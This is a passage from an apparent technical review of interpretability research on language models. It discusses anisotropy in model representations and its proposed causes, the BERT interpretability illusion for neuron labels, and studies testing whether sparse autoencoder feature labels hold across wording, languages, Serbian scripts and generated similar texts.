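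Context still changes a word's vector, but by less than the 2019 figures for late layers suggest, and information about which word it is remains available through the last layer. The replication did not cover maximum explainable variance or the finding that function words vary most. Cho and colleagues separately support the finding about function words, though a rogue dimension that varies between tokens could have distorted their ranking of words. Their design reduces this risk somewhat because they used the same templates for every word, so a dimension that tracks position would affect all words about equally.

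Anisotropy may also partly explain a finding in newer models. Scott and colleagues found that the distance between an ambiguous word's two vectors shrinks in late layers of Llama and Qwen, even though the predictions for the two sentences keep moving apart. If the vectors' component along a shared direction grows in those layers, cosine distances will shrink whether or not the senses become harder to separate. Ma and colleagues subtracted a baseline from their D-scores, but the example with the word's two occurrences shows that this does not undo the shrinkage.

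### Competing explanations of the cause

The oldest explanation for anisotropy starts with rare tokens. A model computes the logit for token $i$ as the dot product of that token's output vector $e_i$ and the final state $h$. Each training step pulls the correct token's vector toward $h$ and pushes all the others away. A rare token is almost never correct, so training keeps pushing its vector away from the states the model produces. *Rare Tokens Degenerate All Tokens* (2021) reports that freezing the vectors of rare tokens during training was enough to reduce the problem for the whole vocabulary.

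*Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk, 2025) points out that this explanation is incomplete, because the pushes and pulls cancel. Suppose the model gives the correct one of three tokens a probability of 0.7 and the others 0.2 and 0.1. Their vectors then move in proportion to $+0.3h$, $-0.2h$ and $-0.1h$, which sum to zero. The average vector therefore never moves under plain gradient descent.

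But developers mostly train language models with Adam, which divides each parameter's update by the usual size of its gradients. Gradients for rare tokens tend to be small, so Adam enlarges their updates. If it doubled the third token's push, the total would be $-0.1h$ and the average vector would start to drift.

Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk changed the Adam optimizer so that all token vectors share one scaling factor. In a model with 125 million parameters trained on 20 billion tokens, the length of the mean token vector fell from 82% of a typical vector's length to 3%. The correlation between the vectors' similarities and human ratings rose from 0.05 to 0.57. Because they changed only the optimizer, this is strong evidence that it causes anisotropy in the token vectors a model looks up before context has any effect. Vectors in later layers could be anisotropic for other reasons.

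Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, argue that attention itself is one cause of anisotropy. They found strong anisotropy in models that read characters or bytes, which have no large vocabulary of rare tokens. They also found it in every layer of the speech models they tested and in two of the four vision transformers. Most image models that use convolution instead of attention had little anisotropy.

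Godey and colleagues propose a mechanism based on how attention chooses which tokens to copy from. Each token has a query vector and a key vector, and the product of one token's query with another's key determines how much attention the first pays to the second. In saved versions of BERT from different stages of training, the average query and the average key came to point in either the same or opposite directions. This made the products larger and helped attention concentrate on a few tokens. They acknowledge that they show a correlation, and they do not prove that sharp attention requires anisotropy.

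Machina and Mercer (2024) took the opposite view in *Anisotropy Is Not Inherent to Transformers*. They found that the Pythia models are less anisotropic than other transformers, according to Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026) in *Global Divergence, Local Convergence*. Pythia uses attention throughout, so attention doesn't make extreme anisotropy inevitable.

Ben-Artzy and Schwartz nevertheless found that attention contributes to anisotropy. They compared Pythia with Mamba, an architecture that carries context forward in a running state instead of using attention. A single direction accounted for much more of the variance in Pythia than in Mamba. In Jamba2, which mixes attention and Mamba layers, the share of variance along a single direction rose after each attention layer and fell over the Mamba layers that followed.

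*Lost in State Space* (2026) complicates the comparison because it reports an average cosine similarity of 0.9999 in a small Mamba model. But that figure is for Mamba's running state, whereas Ben-Artzy and Schwartz studied the residual stream.

In *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) propose that anisotropy develops during training. They assume that vectors with related meanings lie near a smooth curved surface. The vectors of frequent tokens stay within a small distance $t$ of their average position, so they occupy a small patch of the surface that is almost flat. A vector that moves a distance $t$ along this patch leaves the flat plane by only about $t^2$, or about 0.01 when $t$ is 0.1. Updates to the next layer's weights scale with these displacements, so they are larger for directions within the plane. The layer comes to depend more on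 those directions, and later updates strengthen them further until a few directions dominate.

Frequent tokens varied less between stages of training in Pythia and SmolLM2, with a correlation of about −0.5 between log-frequency and distance from the average position. The pattern was weak or absent in the averages for EuroBERT. Bernas and colleagues then identified the main directions of variation early in training in ten models, and compared the gradients along them with those along the same number of other directions. In the middle layer of the larger EuroBERT model, gradient energy per direction was 21 times higher along the main directions than along the others early in training, but only about twice as high late in training.

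Part of that result probably follows from the experiment's design. The gradient for a layer's weights is the product of an error signal and the layer's input, so it tends to be largest where the input varies most, and the researchers chose the directions on that basis. The result is consistent with their theory, but they would probably have found much the same thing if the theory were wrong.

The causes of anisotropy may well differ between token vectors, deeper layers and rogue dimensions. Elhage and colleagues point out that the residual stream has no natural coordinates, so it is odd that so much depends on single ones. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) attributes outliers of this kind to the optimizer rather than the architecture. Adam is a plausible cause because it scales each coordinate separately.

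### Current models

Newer models are still strongly anisotropic. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) reports that the average similarity of unrelated pieces of code was at least 0.74 in every layer of CodeLlama and at least 0.84 in every layer of Qwen2.5-Coder. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) compares six large models and finds that GPT-OSS-120B's token vectors are about 60 times as anisotropic as those of the next most anisotropic model.

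Two models can have the same high average similarity between their vectors even though those vectors are arranged very differently. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* reports an average of 0.99 for both OPT-6.7B and Qwen3-8B. But OPT's vectors vary around a large shared offset, and capturing 98% of their variance took 3,477 directions, compared with only two for Qwen3.

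A probe did no better than chance at identifying a text's language from that plane. It was right 96% to 99% of the time when it used the remaining directions, which held 2% of the variance. The researchers recommend publishing any similarity score with the average similarity of random pairs and the number of directions that hold most of the variance.

Some current models also have something similar to rogue dimensions. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) describes massive activations, which are values orders of magnitude above normal in a few coordinates, in Llama and Qwen models. In Llama 2 7B, the second of 32 layers adds them to the residual stream, and the second-to-last layer cancels them. The study did not measure anisotropy, and because massive activations occur on only a few tokens, they may not raise the average similarity of random pairs. But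 they would dominate any similarity score that involved one of those tokens.

Anisotropy does not necessarily harm a model. Among the 21 models in the multilingual comparison, the two families that best transferred what they had learned in English to other languages, Qwen3 and SmolLM3, were also the most anisotropic. Sun, Canziani and LeCun's group suppressed massive activations without making the model worse at predicting text, so these outliers seem dispensable.

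A loss of isotropy can be a sign of useful structure. If vectors form clusters, much of their variance lies along the lines between the clusters, so it can't be spread evenly across all directions. *Isotropy, Clusters, and Classifiers* (2024) makes this argument mathematically, though under idealized conditions. Coskun, Rottach and colleagues (2026), in *Isotropy Cliffs*, observed this pattern in five Qwen, Llama and Mistral models answering multiple-choice questions. In each model, the vectors abruptly became less isotropic at one point in the middle or late layers, where they also separated into clusters by answer.

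On one benchmark, decoding Qwen3-8B's answer directly from layer 23 gave the right choice 33% of the time, compared with 96% from layer 24. Accuracy fell when the researchers prevented the drop in isotropy. This finding concerns how evenly variance is spread, so it does not imply that a large constant offset is also useful.

### Consequences for descriptions of units

Anisotropy can make estimates of contextual variation too low or too high. Raw cosines make a word's vectors look more stable than they are, because even unrelated words have similar vectors. Subtracting a high baseline can make the same word seem to have no stable representation. Neither result is evidence about whether the meaning of the word, or of any unit, changes with context.

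For a shared offset, simple algebra shows why. Suppose that a unit's value depends on $w \cdot h + b$, where $w$ is its vector of input weights and $b$ is a constant. If every $h$ is the sum of a fixed offset $\mu$ and a part $\delta$ that varies between tokens, then

$$w\cdot h+b = w\cdot\delta + (w\cdot\mu+b)$$

The term in parentheses is the same for every token, so the offset only shifts the point at which the unit becomes active. In the opening example, a unit that reads the second coordinate has value 1 on the first vector and 0 on the second, whether the first coordinate is 10 or 10,000.

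Many layers rescale their input vector by its length before using it, so a huge value in one coordinate shrinks all the others. Sun, Canziani and LeCun's group found that this makes the inputs nearly constant across tokens with massive activations. A unit that receives those inputs will have almost the same value on such tokens whatever the text is about, so including these tokens in an average would make the unit look less dependent on context than it is on other tokens.

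A rogue dimension that varies can change what a unit responds to, but a fixed label may still describe the unit's responses. For example, whether a token fits the label "the first token of a text, or a period" depends on context, but the label means the same thing everywhere.

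## What neurons respond to in different collections of text

A neuron's label usually comes from the passages on which the neuron is most active, so the label can depend heavily on the choice of texts. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) discovered this in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* when they took patterns that had looked clear in one collection of sentences and tried to confirm them in a second.

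### Neuron 221

The researchers used 624,712 sentences from four collections: questions from the website Quora, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels. They gave BERT one sentence at a time and recorded a vector of 768 coordinates from the final layer for each sentence. They treated each coordinate as a neuron and looked at the sentences in each collection that gave it the highest values.

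On Quora, neuron 221 was most active on questions about the meaning of songs, such as "Mad World" by Tears for Fears. In the question-answering passages, the top sentences began with dates. One was about plans for a football stadium in 2006, and another was about a pilot who rammed a German bomber in 1940. In the novels, the top sentences described characters taking something out, such as a document from a briefcase, a business card from a pocket, or a walkie-talkie from a coat. Someone who saw only one of these collections could label the neuron confidently, but the three labels would have nothing in common. Bolukbasi and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion.

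BERT's input was only the sentence itself, so neuron 221 would have the same value on a given sentence whichever collection the sentence came from. Because only the sample of sentences changed, the study is evidence that labels depend on the sample. This is a weaker claim than that a neuron's response to a word changes with the surrounding text. All three labels for neuron 221 could be accurate but incomplete.

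The researchers also compared a neuron's ten highest values between pairs of collections. The ranges overlapped in 38% of cases, so sentences from different collections often activated a neuron about equally. In the other 62%, every top sentence from one collection had a higher value than any from the other. A label based on the collection with lower values would describe text that activates the neuron only moderately.

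### Random directions did as well as neurons

To find out how common such patterns are, the researchers had two people read each set of ten sentences and note any property the sentences shared. Each set contained either a neuron's top sentences, the top sentences for a random direction (a mixture of all 768 coordinates with random weights), or sentences drawn at random. The readers knew which collection a set came from, but not whether its sentences were top-activating or random.

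| How the ten sentences were chosen | Sets | Both readers found a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed | Sentences that fit, when there was a pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest on a neuron | 25 | 80% | 12% | 8% | 6.8 |
| Highest on a random direction | 33 | 82% | 0% | 18% | 6.9 |
| At random | 29 | 14% | 48% | 38% | 5.1 |

Across the four collections, each neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns on average.

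The random directions produced patterns as often as the neurons did, even though training gave those directions no role of their own. A convincing pattern in a neuron's top sentences is therefore not evidence that the neuron is a meaningful unit. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* and similar projects label sparse autoencoder features instead of neurons, but they may face a similar problem. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that feature labels score about as well when the underlying model has random weights.

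The samples were small, and *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, notes that the study gives no confidence intervals. With 20 successes in 25 sets, a 95% interval runs from about 59% to 93%, so the true rates for neurons and random directions could differ noticeably. But both rates differ from the rate for random sentences by too much for chance in sampling to explain.

The study describes the 25 sets as 25 neurons, but its counts for the four collections add up to 25, so the readers can't have judged 25 neurons in all four. It is unclear how many neurons the average of 2.5 patterns covers.

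There is also a reason to expect neurons and random directions to do equally well here. The final-layer vector comes from the residual stream, which has no natural coordinates. Apart from rogue dimensions, there is little reason to think a coordinate of this vector has a clearer meaning than any other direction. There is more reason to think so for neurons inside a feed-forward step, because each has its own nonlinear function.

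### Where the patterns come from

Bolukbasi and colleagues propose three causes. One is that the four collections occupy separate regions of BERT's vector space. A linear classifier could identify a sentence's collection from its vector with high accuracy. The sentences farthest along a direction in one region may therefore be unrelated to those farthest along it in another.

This explains why the patterns differ, but not why they exist. The proposed reason they exist is that sentences with similar vectors tend to be similar in topic or form. The top ten sentences often have similar vectors, so they share a topic even if the direction has nothing to do with that topic.

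To test this, the researchers compared the distances among a direction's top sentences with the distances from those sentences to their nearest neighbors. A score of 1 would mean the two sets of distances had the same distribution. Directions with a pattern averaged 0.026, and those without one averaged 0.010. The difference is statistically significant, but both scores are so low that they only weakly support the claim that neighborhoods are the main source of the patterns.

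The remaining cause is human error. One reader reported 0.56 patterns per direction and another reported 1.6. But labels can change with the sample even when no person assigns them. *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (2022) used an automatic method to label neurons in an image model, and the method labeled one neuron "chair" with one set of images and "horse" with another.

Top-activating examples are also an unusual sample of any collection. Among the Quora questions, the 1% that lay farthest from the others filled 48% of the places in the neurons' top-ten lists. A single question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was in the top ten for 56 of the 768 neurons. The illusion persisted when the researchers left out the most distant 10% of questions, so outliers don't explain it. But outliers can make the top examples for different neurons overlap heavily, which makes some patterns look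 more common than they are.

### Global, dataset-level and local concepts

Suppose that the top ten sentences for some direction in a collection of forum posts are all about cooking. Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish three kinds of concept that could produce this result:

- If cooking is a global concept, sentences farther along the direction are more often about food in forum posts, in novels and in any other text.
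- If it is a dataset-level concept, the same gradual increase occurs in forum posts but not in novels.
- If it is a local concept, the recipes merely form a cluster that happens to lie at the far end. Sentences halfway along the direction are no more about food than those at the start.

The top ten forum posts would look the same in all three cases. We can distinguish the cases only by looking at the rest of the range and at other collections.

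The researchers looked for global concepts by using words as stand-ins. They took 915 tokens common in all four collections, sorted each collection's sentences into five groups by a neuron's value, and checked whether a token's frequency rose or fell steadily from group to group. In any single collection, 23% to 30% of neuron-token pairs showed such a trend, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.9% showed a trend in all four collections, and about 1.6% changed in the same direction in all four.

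These percentages are small but far above chance, so BERT seems to have some global directions. The tokens that most often changed steadily included the quotation mark, "can" and "is". Some of these results may reflect sentence length, because longer sentences contain more of most tokens. Most steady trends held in only some collections, which is what dataset-level concepts would produce.

### How far the BERT result carries over

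The 2021 study examined the vector for a special token that BERT places before every sentence. Researchers often use this vector as a summary of the sentence. A summary has to reflect topic, grammar and style at once, so a single coordinate of it may be unusually hard to label. Labeling pipelines for generative models instead record a neuron's activation on each token. Bolukbasi and colleagues left the study of individual tokens to later work. They looked informally at layers 2 and 7 and believe that the illusion occurs there too.

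In *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*, Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2023) studied BERT's neurons at the position of a word. For each of 924 neurons across the 12 layers, they found the vocabulary item that activated it most. They also optimized an artificial input to activate each neuron as strongly as possible. These vocabulary items produced an average activation of 1.3, about 3% of the 42.5 that the artificial inputs produced.

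Baeumel and colleagues take this as a warning against labeling neurons with words. But BERT never receives such artificial inputs in normal use, so the unused 97% may not matter to its behavior. They also presented each word alone, so their result is not evidence about how a neuron responds to a word in context.

Nobody appears to have repeated the 2021 experiment directly on a current generative model, but later studies address parts of it, including the comparison between neurons and random directions. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) ran 100 million tokens through five copies of GPT-2 medium that differed only in their random starting weights. For each feed-forward neuron in one copy, they looked for a neuron in the others that was active on the same tokens. As a baseline, they looked for matches among random mixtures of neurons.

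Of the 98,304 neurons in one copy, 1,253 had a correlation with their matches at least 0.5 above the baseline. These universal neurons usually had a clear meaning. One was active almost exactly when the previous token contained a comma, and others responded to medical text or to places in Japan. In GPT-2 small, 4.2% of neurons were universal. The values of the other neurons mostly followed a bell curve, as those of a random mixture would.

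Gurnee and colleagues also avoided relying on top examples. They tested labels that a program could apply to every token, such as "contains a digit", and calculated how much of the neuron's variation each one explained:

$$1-\frac{(1-\beta)\,\sigma^2(v\mid y=0)+\beta\,\sigma^2(v\mid y=1)}{\sigma^2(v)}$$

Here $v$ is the neuron's value, $y$ is 1 on tokens that fit the label and 0 on the rest, $\beta$ is the share of tokens that fit, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance. The result is 1 if the label accounts for all the variation and 0 if it accounts for none. It reflects weak activations, which a list of top passages leaves out.

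A minority of neurons in generative models therefore stand out from random directions. Neurons may also be more useful units than their reputation suggests. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that feed-forward neurons are as sparse as sparse autoencoder features. But good short labels are rare. OpenAI found labels that scored at least 0.8 for just over 1,000 of GPT-2's 307,200 neurons, and warned that even these could fail on unfamiliar kinds of text.

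### Neurons with several behaviors

*Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings* (Foote, 2024) presents a way to separate the different reasons a neuron in GPT-2 small is active. A neuron multiplies each coordinate of its input by a weight and adds up the products. Foote keeps the list of products, since two passages can reach the same total through different coordinates. He then clusters passages with similar lists.

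One neuron in layer 7 had six clusters, some of them related. Another had a common behavior and a rare one, and strong examples of the common behavior outnumbered the rest by almost 50 to 1. A random sample of ten of these examples would show only the common behavior about 82% of the time. Foote kept at most 100 examples per neuron, so the evidence for the rare behavior probably consists of about two passages. *NeuronScope* (2026) applies a similar idea to newer models and writes several descriptions for each neuron.

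Huang and colleagues describe a GPT-2 XL neuron whose response to a word depends on the preceding text. Its label was "days of the week", but it also responded to "Google" and "Facebook" after the word "on", and it failed to respond to some days that did not follow "on". Whether the label works therefore depends on the surrounding text as well as the choice of sample.

A comparison on Llama 3.1 8B suggests that labels still depend on the texts used to write them. In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) split a neuron's weights into dozens of simpler directions without using any text. A language model then described each direction from the tokens closest to it and the passages that activated it most in the Pile, a large mixed collection of text. The researchers combined these descriptions into one for the whole neuron. For 150 neurons,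 they compared the combined descriptions with simpler ones, which a language model had written from the tokens closest to each neuron's weights and the 20 Pile passages that activated it most. Another language model judged which description better explained why the neuron was active on a given passage.

On new top passages from the Pile, the two kinds of description were nearly tied. The combined descriptions won more clearly on passages ranked 100 to 500 and on top passages from another collection, FineWeb. Labels from a more elaborate pipeline that also starts from top passages did worst on ranks 100 to 500, where the combined descriptions won 63% to 69% of comparisons. The researchers were testing their own method. Its descriptions combine dozens of smaller ones, each with its own passages, so they may win partly because they are based on a wider range of text.

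### Neurons tied to one next token

Some neurons may be less prone to the illusion because of what they do to the output. Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, study next-token neurons, whose output weights closely match the vector of one vocabulary token. They score neuron $i$ by its best match:

$$s_i=\max_{t}\; w_{\text{out}}^{i}\cdot e^{t}$$

where $w_{\text{out}}^{i}$ is what the neuron adds to the residual stream when active and $e^{t}$ is the vector for token $t$. The score depends only on weights, so it is the same in every context. When such a neuron is active near the end of the model, it pushes the prediction toward its token, and few layers remain to change the effect.

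A neuron can promote the same word in different kinds of text. In GPT-2 Large, one neuron promotes the word "number". One attention head helps activate it in phrases about rankings, such as "debuted at number one", and another in phrases like "passport number". A label based on either kind of phrase alone would be too narrow, but "predicts 'number'" fits both.

Neo and colleagues argue that next-token neurons are likely to behave consistently, but they did not test this across separate collections. They drew their passages from the Pile, and all 50 sets of top-activating passages included text from at least two of its component collections, with 46 including text from at least three. They looked only at strong activations and acknowledge that a neuron could behave differently at lower ones.

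The contexts were hard to describe. GPT-4 wrote an explanation of when each attention head helps to activate a neuron, then used it to classify new passages. Its average accuracy in GPT-2 Large, with active and inactive cases weighted equally, was about 0.58, compared with 0.5 for guessing. So the conditions that activate a neuron may have no simple label even when its effect does.

### What top activations leave out

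Weak activations can have a different meaning from strong ones. *Fluent dreaming for language models* (2024) examines a neuron in Pythia 12B that seems to detect phrases such as "for example", and also responds to the Spanish "ejemplo". Activations above 5 come mainly from such phrases, but weaker ones do not. But showing the explainer passages from the whole range of activations does not always improve the label. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* describes one feature whose label improved with such passages and another, about food, whose label became much worse.

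In many current models, a list of the highest values also misses half of the range. A feed-forward neuron in Llama multiplies two readings of its input $x$:

$$a=\sigma(w_{\text{gate}}\cdot x)\,(w_{\text{in}}\cdot x)$$

The first factor is mostly positive and controls whether the neuron is active, while the second can have either sign. A large negative activation affects the output as much as a positive one of the same size, but in the opposite direction. Avrahamy and colleagues therefore write separate descriptions for positive and negative activations.

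Top passages also can't show that a neuron responds to text the collection doesn't contain. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) measures how much a label changes when researchers resample the texts or images behind it. This can expose a label that depends on a few examples that happened to be sampled, but resampling Quora questions would not turn up the novels that activate neuron 221. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) starts from the weights of GPT-2 small instead, and finds neurons that respond to broad properties of the context, including some that were inactive on the sampled text.

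Top passages also don't show what a neuron does to the output. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons in the last layers of GPT-2 medium that lower the logits of a group of tokens, such as years. These neurons are active far more often when the next token belongs to that group, perhaps because they moderate a prediction that other neurons have already made. Someone who read only the passages would probably conclude that the neuron for years predicts them, when it lowers their logits. Lin's method based labels like "say 8" on the tokens that followed each peak, so such labels could be wrong in the same way.

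Another neuron in the last layer adds a large vector to the residual stream, but this vector has almost no direct effect on any logit. The model rescales the residual stream just before computing the logits, so adding the vector shrinks everything else in the stream. When Gurnee and colleagues set the neuron to a high value, the order of the likely next tokens hardly changed, but the model's predictions usually became less certain, and sometimes more certain.

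## Controlled tests of feature labels across wording, language and word sense

Researchers design sparse autoencoders to give each feature one meaning, so a fixed label should be more likely to hold in every context for a feature than for a neuron. Bolukbasi and colleagues compared collections of text that differed in topic, style and length at once. Later studies test features more strictly, using texts that differ in a known respect, such as wording, language, script or the sense of a word.

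A feature can fail such a test for three reasons. Suppose a feature labeled "dogs" is inactive on a sentence about a poodle. The label may be wrong, because the feature responds to parks and the passages used to write the label happened to be about dogs in parks. The feature may be narrower than its label, responding to working dogs but not pets. Or its meaning may change with context, so that it responds to dogs in news reports and to bad weather in novels.

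If a feature's old label was wrong or too broad, a more accurate one would be enough, but no simple label would fit a feature whose meaning changes between contexts. A feature's inactivity in another context doesn't by itself show that its meaning has changed, because showing that also requires finding out what the feature responds to there.

### One meaning in two scripts and three languages

People write Serbian in both Latin and Cyrillic letters, and a fixed table converts one script into the other without losing anything. In *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, Karne (2026) used this to change a sentence's script while keeping its language, wording and meaning the same.

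The test set has 300 sentences from news, children's reference books and travel guides, each in English, Russian, Serbian Cyrillic and Serbian Latin. Each sentence also has a paraphrase and an unrelated sentence of similar length, both in all four forms, which makes 3,600 texts. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the paraphrases and translated them. Native speakers then checked them and corrected 4% of the English ones, 9% of the Russian ones and 29% of the Serbian ones.

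Karne ran the texts through Gemma 3 27B and recorded which features were active on the last token of each, using a dictionary of 16,384 features for every layer. If $F(s)$ is the set of features active on text $s$, the overlap between two texts is their Jaccard index, the number of features they share divided by the number active on at least one of them:

$$J(s,s')=\frac{|F(s)\cap F(s')|}{|F(s)\cup F(s')|}$$

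| Texts compared | What differs | Average overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Serbian Cyrillic and Serbian Latin | Script | 0.73 |
| English and English paraphrase | Wording | 0.63 |
| Serbian Cyrillic and Russian | Language | 0.50 |
| English and Russian paraphrase | Script, language and wording | 0.39 |
| English and unrelated Russian | All of these and the meaning | 0.13 |

At layer 31, a text activated about 22 features on average. If two texts activate 22 each, an overlap of 0.39 means they share about 12 features, and an overlap of 0.13 means about 5. Overlap between texts with the same meaning peaked at 0.57 in the lower-middle layers. Llama 3.1 8B showed a similar pattern with lower values. Many features therefore respond to something that stays the same in translation.

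### How often features missed the Serbian version

A high overlap between sets of features doesn't guarantee that any one feature is reliable. To test individual features, Karne first selected feature-sentence pairs where the feature was active on both the English original and the Russian paraphrase. The two texts share only their content, so a feature active on both probably responds to content.

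The labels came from Neuronpedia, which had them for four of the model's 62 layers. A language model sorted the labels, and Karne kept only features whose labels described content, such as "diseases and conditions", and dropped those with labels about formatting, script or a particular language. The miss rate for a version $c$ of the sentences is then the share of pairs in which the feature is inactive on that version:

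$$\text{MR}_\ell(c)=\frac{1}{|P_\ell|}\sum_{(i,s)\in P_\ell}\mathbf{1}\left[i\notin F_\ell(s_c)\right]$$

Here $P_\ell$ is the set of selected pairs at layer $\ell$, $s_c$ is version $c$ of sentence $s$, and the bracketed term is 1 if feature $i$ is inactive and 0 if it is active.

| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian Latin | Serbian Cyrillic | Cyrillic misses per Latin miss |
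|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% | 1.02 |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% | 1.11 |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% | 1.17 |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% | 1.35 |

At layer 53, the features missed 7.3% of English paraphrases and 30.1% of Serbian sentences, averaged over the Latin and Cyrillic scripts. They missed Cyrillic sentences 1.35 times as often as Latin ones. A feature labeled "Olympic athletes" was active on the English, Russian and Serbian Latin versions of a sentence about a visually impaired Polish skier, but not on the Serbian Cyrillic version. A "diseases and conditions" feature was active on the Serbian Cyrillic version of a sentence about infectious diseases, but not on the Serbian Latin version.

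The deepest layers tested in two smaller Gemma 3 models gave similar results. The 12-billion-parameter model missed 10.0% of English paraphrases and 32.6% of Serbian sentences, and the 1-billion-parameter model missed 5.9% of the paraphrases and 53.8% of the Serbian sentences. Karne did not repeat the label test on other model families.

The Serbian miss rate may rise with depth partly because the features at deeper layers are more selective. At layer 16, the selected features were also active on about 22% of unrelated English sentences, compared with 5.5% at layer 53. Features that are active this often will be active on many Serbian sentences whether or not they respond to the content. The modest miss rate at layer 16 is therefore weaker evidence of a stable meaning than it seems.

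### Limits of the Serbian comparison

The gap between English and Serbian is partly a result of how Karne selected the features. Each feature had already been active on the English original of the sentence and on its Russian paraphrase. The English paraphrase and the Russian original are rewordings of those texts, so low miss rates on them are expected. Serbian was not used in the selection, so Karne treats the size of the gap as an upper limit. Results for a widely used language that was also left out of the selection, such as French, would help separate the effect of selection from the effect of Serbian. The comparison between the two Serbian scripts doesn't have this problem, because neither script was used in the selection.

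These miss rates also depend only on whether the feature was active on the last token, which is usually a period. The "Olympic athletes" feature could have been active on the Cyrillic word for "skier" and still have counted as a miss. An engineer who scans every token for signs of a topic could see a much lower miss rate.

Serbian also takes more tokens in Cyrillic, about 2.3 per word compared with 2.0 in Latin letters. Karne found that the difference in token count explained only about 3% of the variation in how much the two versions' features overlapped. That calculation covers whole sets of features averaged across layers, so splitting words into smaller pieces may still contribute to the misses at layer 53.

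Karne favors the explanation that features work best on the kinds of text that were most common in training. English makes up 40% to 45% of the pages in Common Crawl, a large public archive of the web, compared with 6% to 7% for Russian and less than 0.3% for Serbian. Most Serbian text online is in Latin script. Miss rates are higher for languages with smaller shares, but three languages are too few to establish the cause, and the shares describe the web as a whole, not Gemma's training data.

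Finally, a different feature may be active instead of the expected one. Karne suggests it could be a more general feature on a related topic. In that case, the model would still represent the skier's sport, and the label would be wrong only in implying that this particular feature would be active.

### Whether the labels or the features were at fault

The miss rate doesn't depend on what a label describes, although Karne presents the misses as failures of labels. Karne used labels only to decide which features to include, and the ratio of Cyrillic to Latin misses was much the same when features with any label at all were included. Describing the content better would not have helped either, because the two Serbian versions of a sentence have identical content and no description of it can fit only one. The misses that occur in only one script therefore come from features that are narrower than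 any content label.

Some of the labels were also wrong. Karne checked 60 misses by hand and judged that 92% of the labels described the feature's top passages at least partly. But the labeled concept was present, at least partly, in only 58% of the missed sentences. In the other cases, the feature had been active on the English and Russian versions for a reason the label left out. For example, a feature labeled "emergency preparedness" was active on a sentence about negotiators and prisoners' demands. The 58% is a rough estimate because it comes from only 60 cases and a single judge who knew the layer and the script. Its 95% interval runs from 46% to 70%.

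The features show little sign of having acquired a different meaning in Serbian. If many of them had, they should have been active on Serbian sentences unrelated to their usual content. At layer 53, they were active on 3.7% of unrelated sentences in Serbian Cyrillic, slightly less than the 5.5% in English. This check is coarse because it would miss a new meaning that seldom came up in 300 sentences.

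### Similar text generated without a label

A test that starts from a label always leaves some doubt about whether the label or the feature is to blame. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, avoid this by never writing a label. They define a feature's sensitivity as the probability that it is active on texts similar to those that activate it, and estimate it in four steps:

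1. Run the model over 2 million tokens of text and collect 15 short passages that activate the feature. Ten are the strongest, and the other five come from a sample that favors higher activations.
2. Show the passages to a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, and ask for ten new texts of the same kind.
3. Run the new texts through the model that contains the feature.
4. Calculate the share of them that activate the feature.

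For instance, if the passages are all about watermelons, one of the new texts might be about a watermelon-eating contest. In early trials, the researchers also gave GPT-4.1-mini a label for the feature, and the new texts activated the feature less often than without one. They believe the labels were sometimes too general, so a test based on labels would have counted some of the labels' errors against the features.

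Their main results come from a dictionary of about a million features for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Most features did well, but of 1,347 with high interpretability scores, 82 (6%) were active on at most half of the new texts, and 23 (2%) on at most a fifth. The labels of these features predict their activations well in the usual tests, where most of the comparison passages are unrelated to the label. As with Huang and colleagues' example of "2001", such passages rarely include cases that fit the label but don't activate the feature.

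With only ten new texts per feature, individual scores are imprecise. A feature that is active on 70% of similar texts would score 0.5 or less about 15% of the time, so some of the 82 may have scored low by chance. Chance is a much less likely explanation for scores of 0.2 or less.

A low score could also mean that GPT-4.1-mini had misunderstood the pattern. To check this, people compared texts with a feature's activating passages without knowing where the texts came from. They rated 79% of the generated texts that had failed to activate the feature "indistinguishable" from the passages, compared with 83% of texts that did activate it. They rated only one of the 62 failed texts "unrelated". These features are thus narrower than the pattern people see in their examples, and a wrong label can't be the reason because no label was involved.

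Average sensitivity was between 0.92 and 0.94 for dictionaries of about 65,000 features and between 0.85 and 0.87 for those of a million, so features in the larger dictionaries missed roughly twice the share of similar texts. Sensitivity also fell with dictionary size in all seven sparse autoencoder designs that Tian and colleagues compared. Miss rates for English paraphrases in the Serbian study were similar, at 7% to 15%, although the model, dictionary and test were all different.

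These averages cover only the features that were easiest to test. The researchers excluded features that were too rare to supply 15 passages, and features that often became inactive when their passages were cut to the ten tokens on either side of the activating one. Together, these rules removed 51% of features in the dictionaries of 65,000 and 79% in those of a million. Features that depend on earlier paragraphs would be among the most likely to be removed, so the study provides little evidence about how distant context affects a feature.

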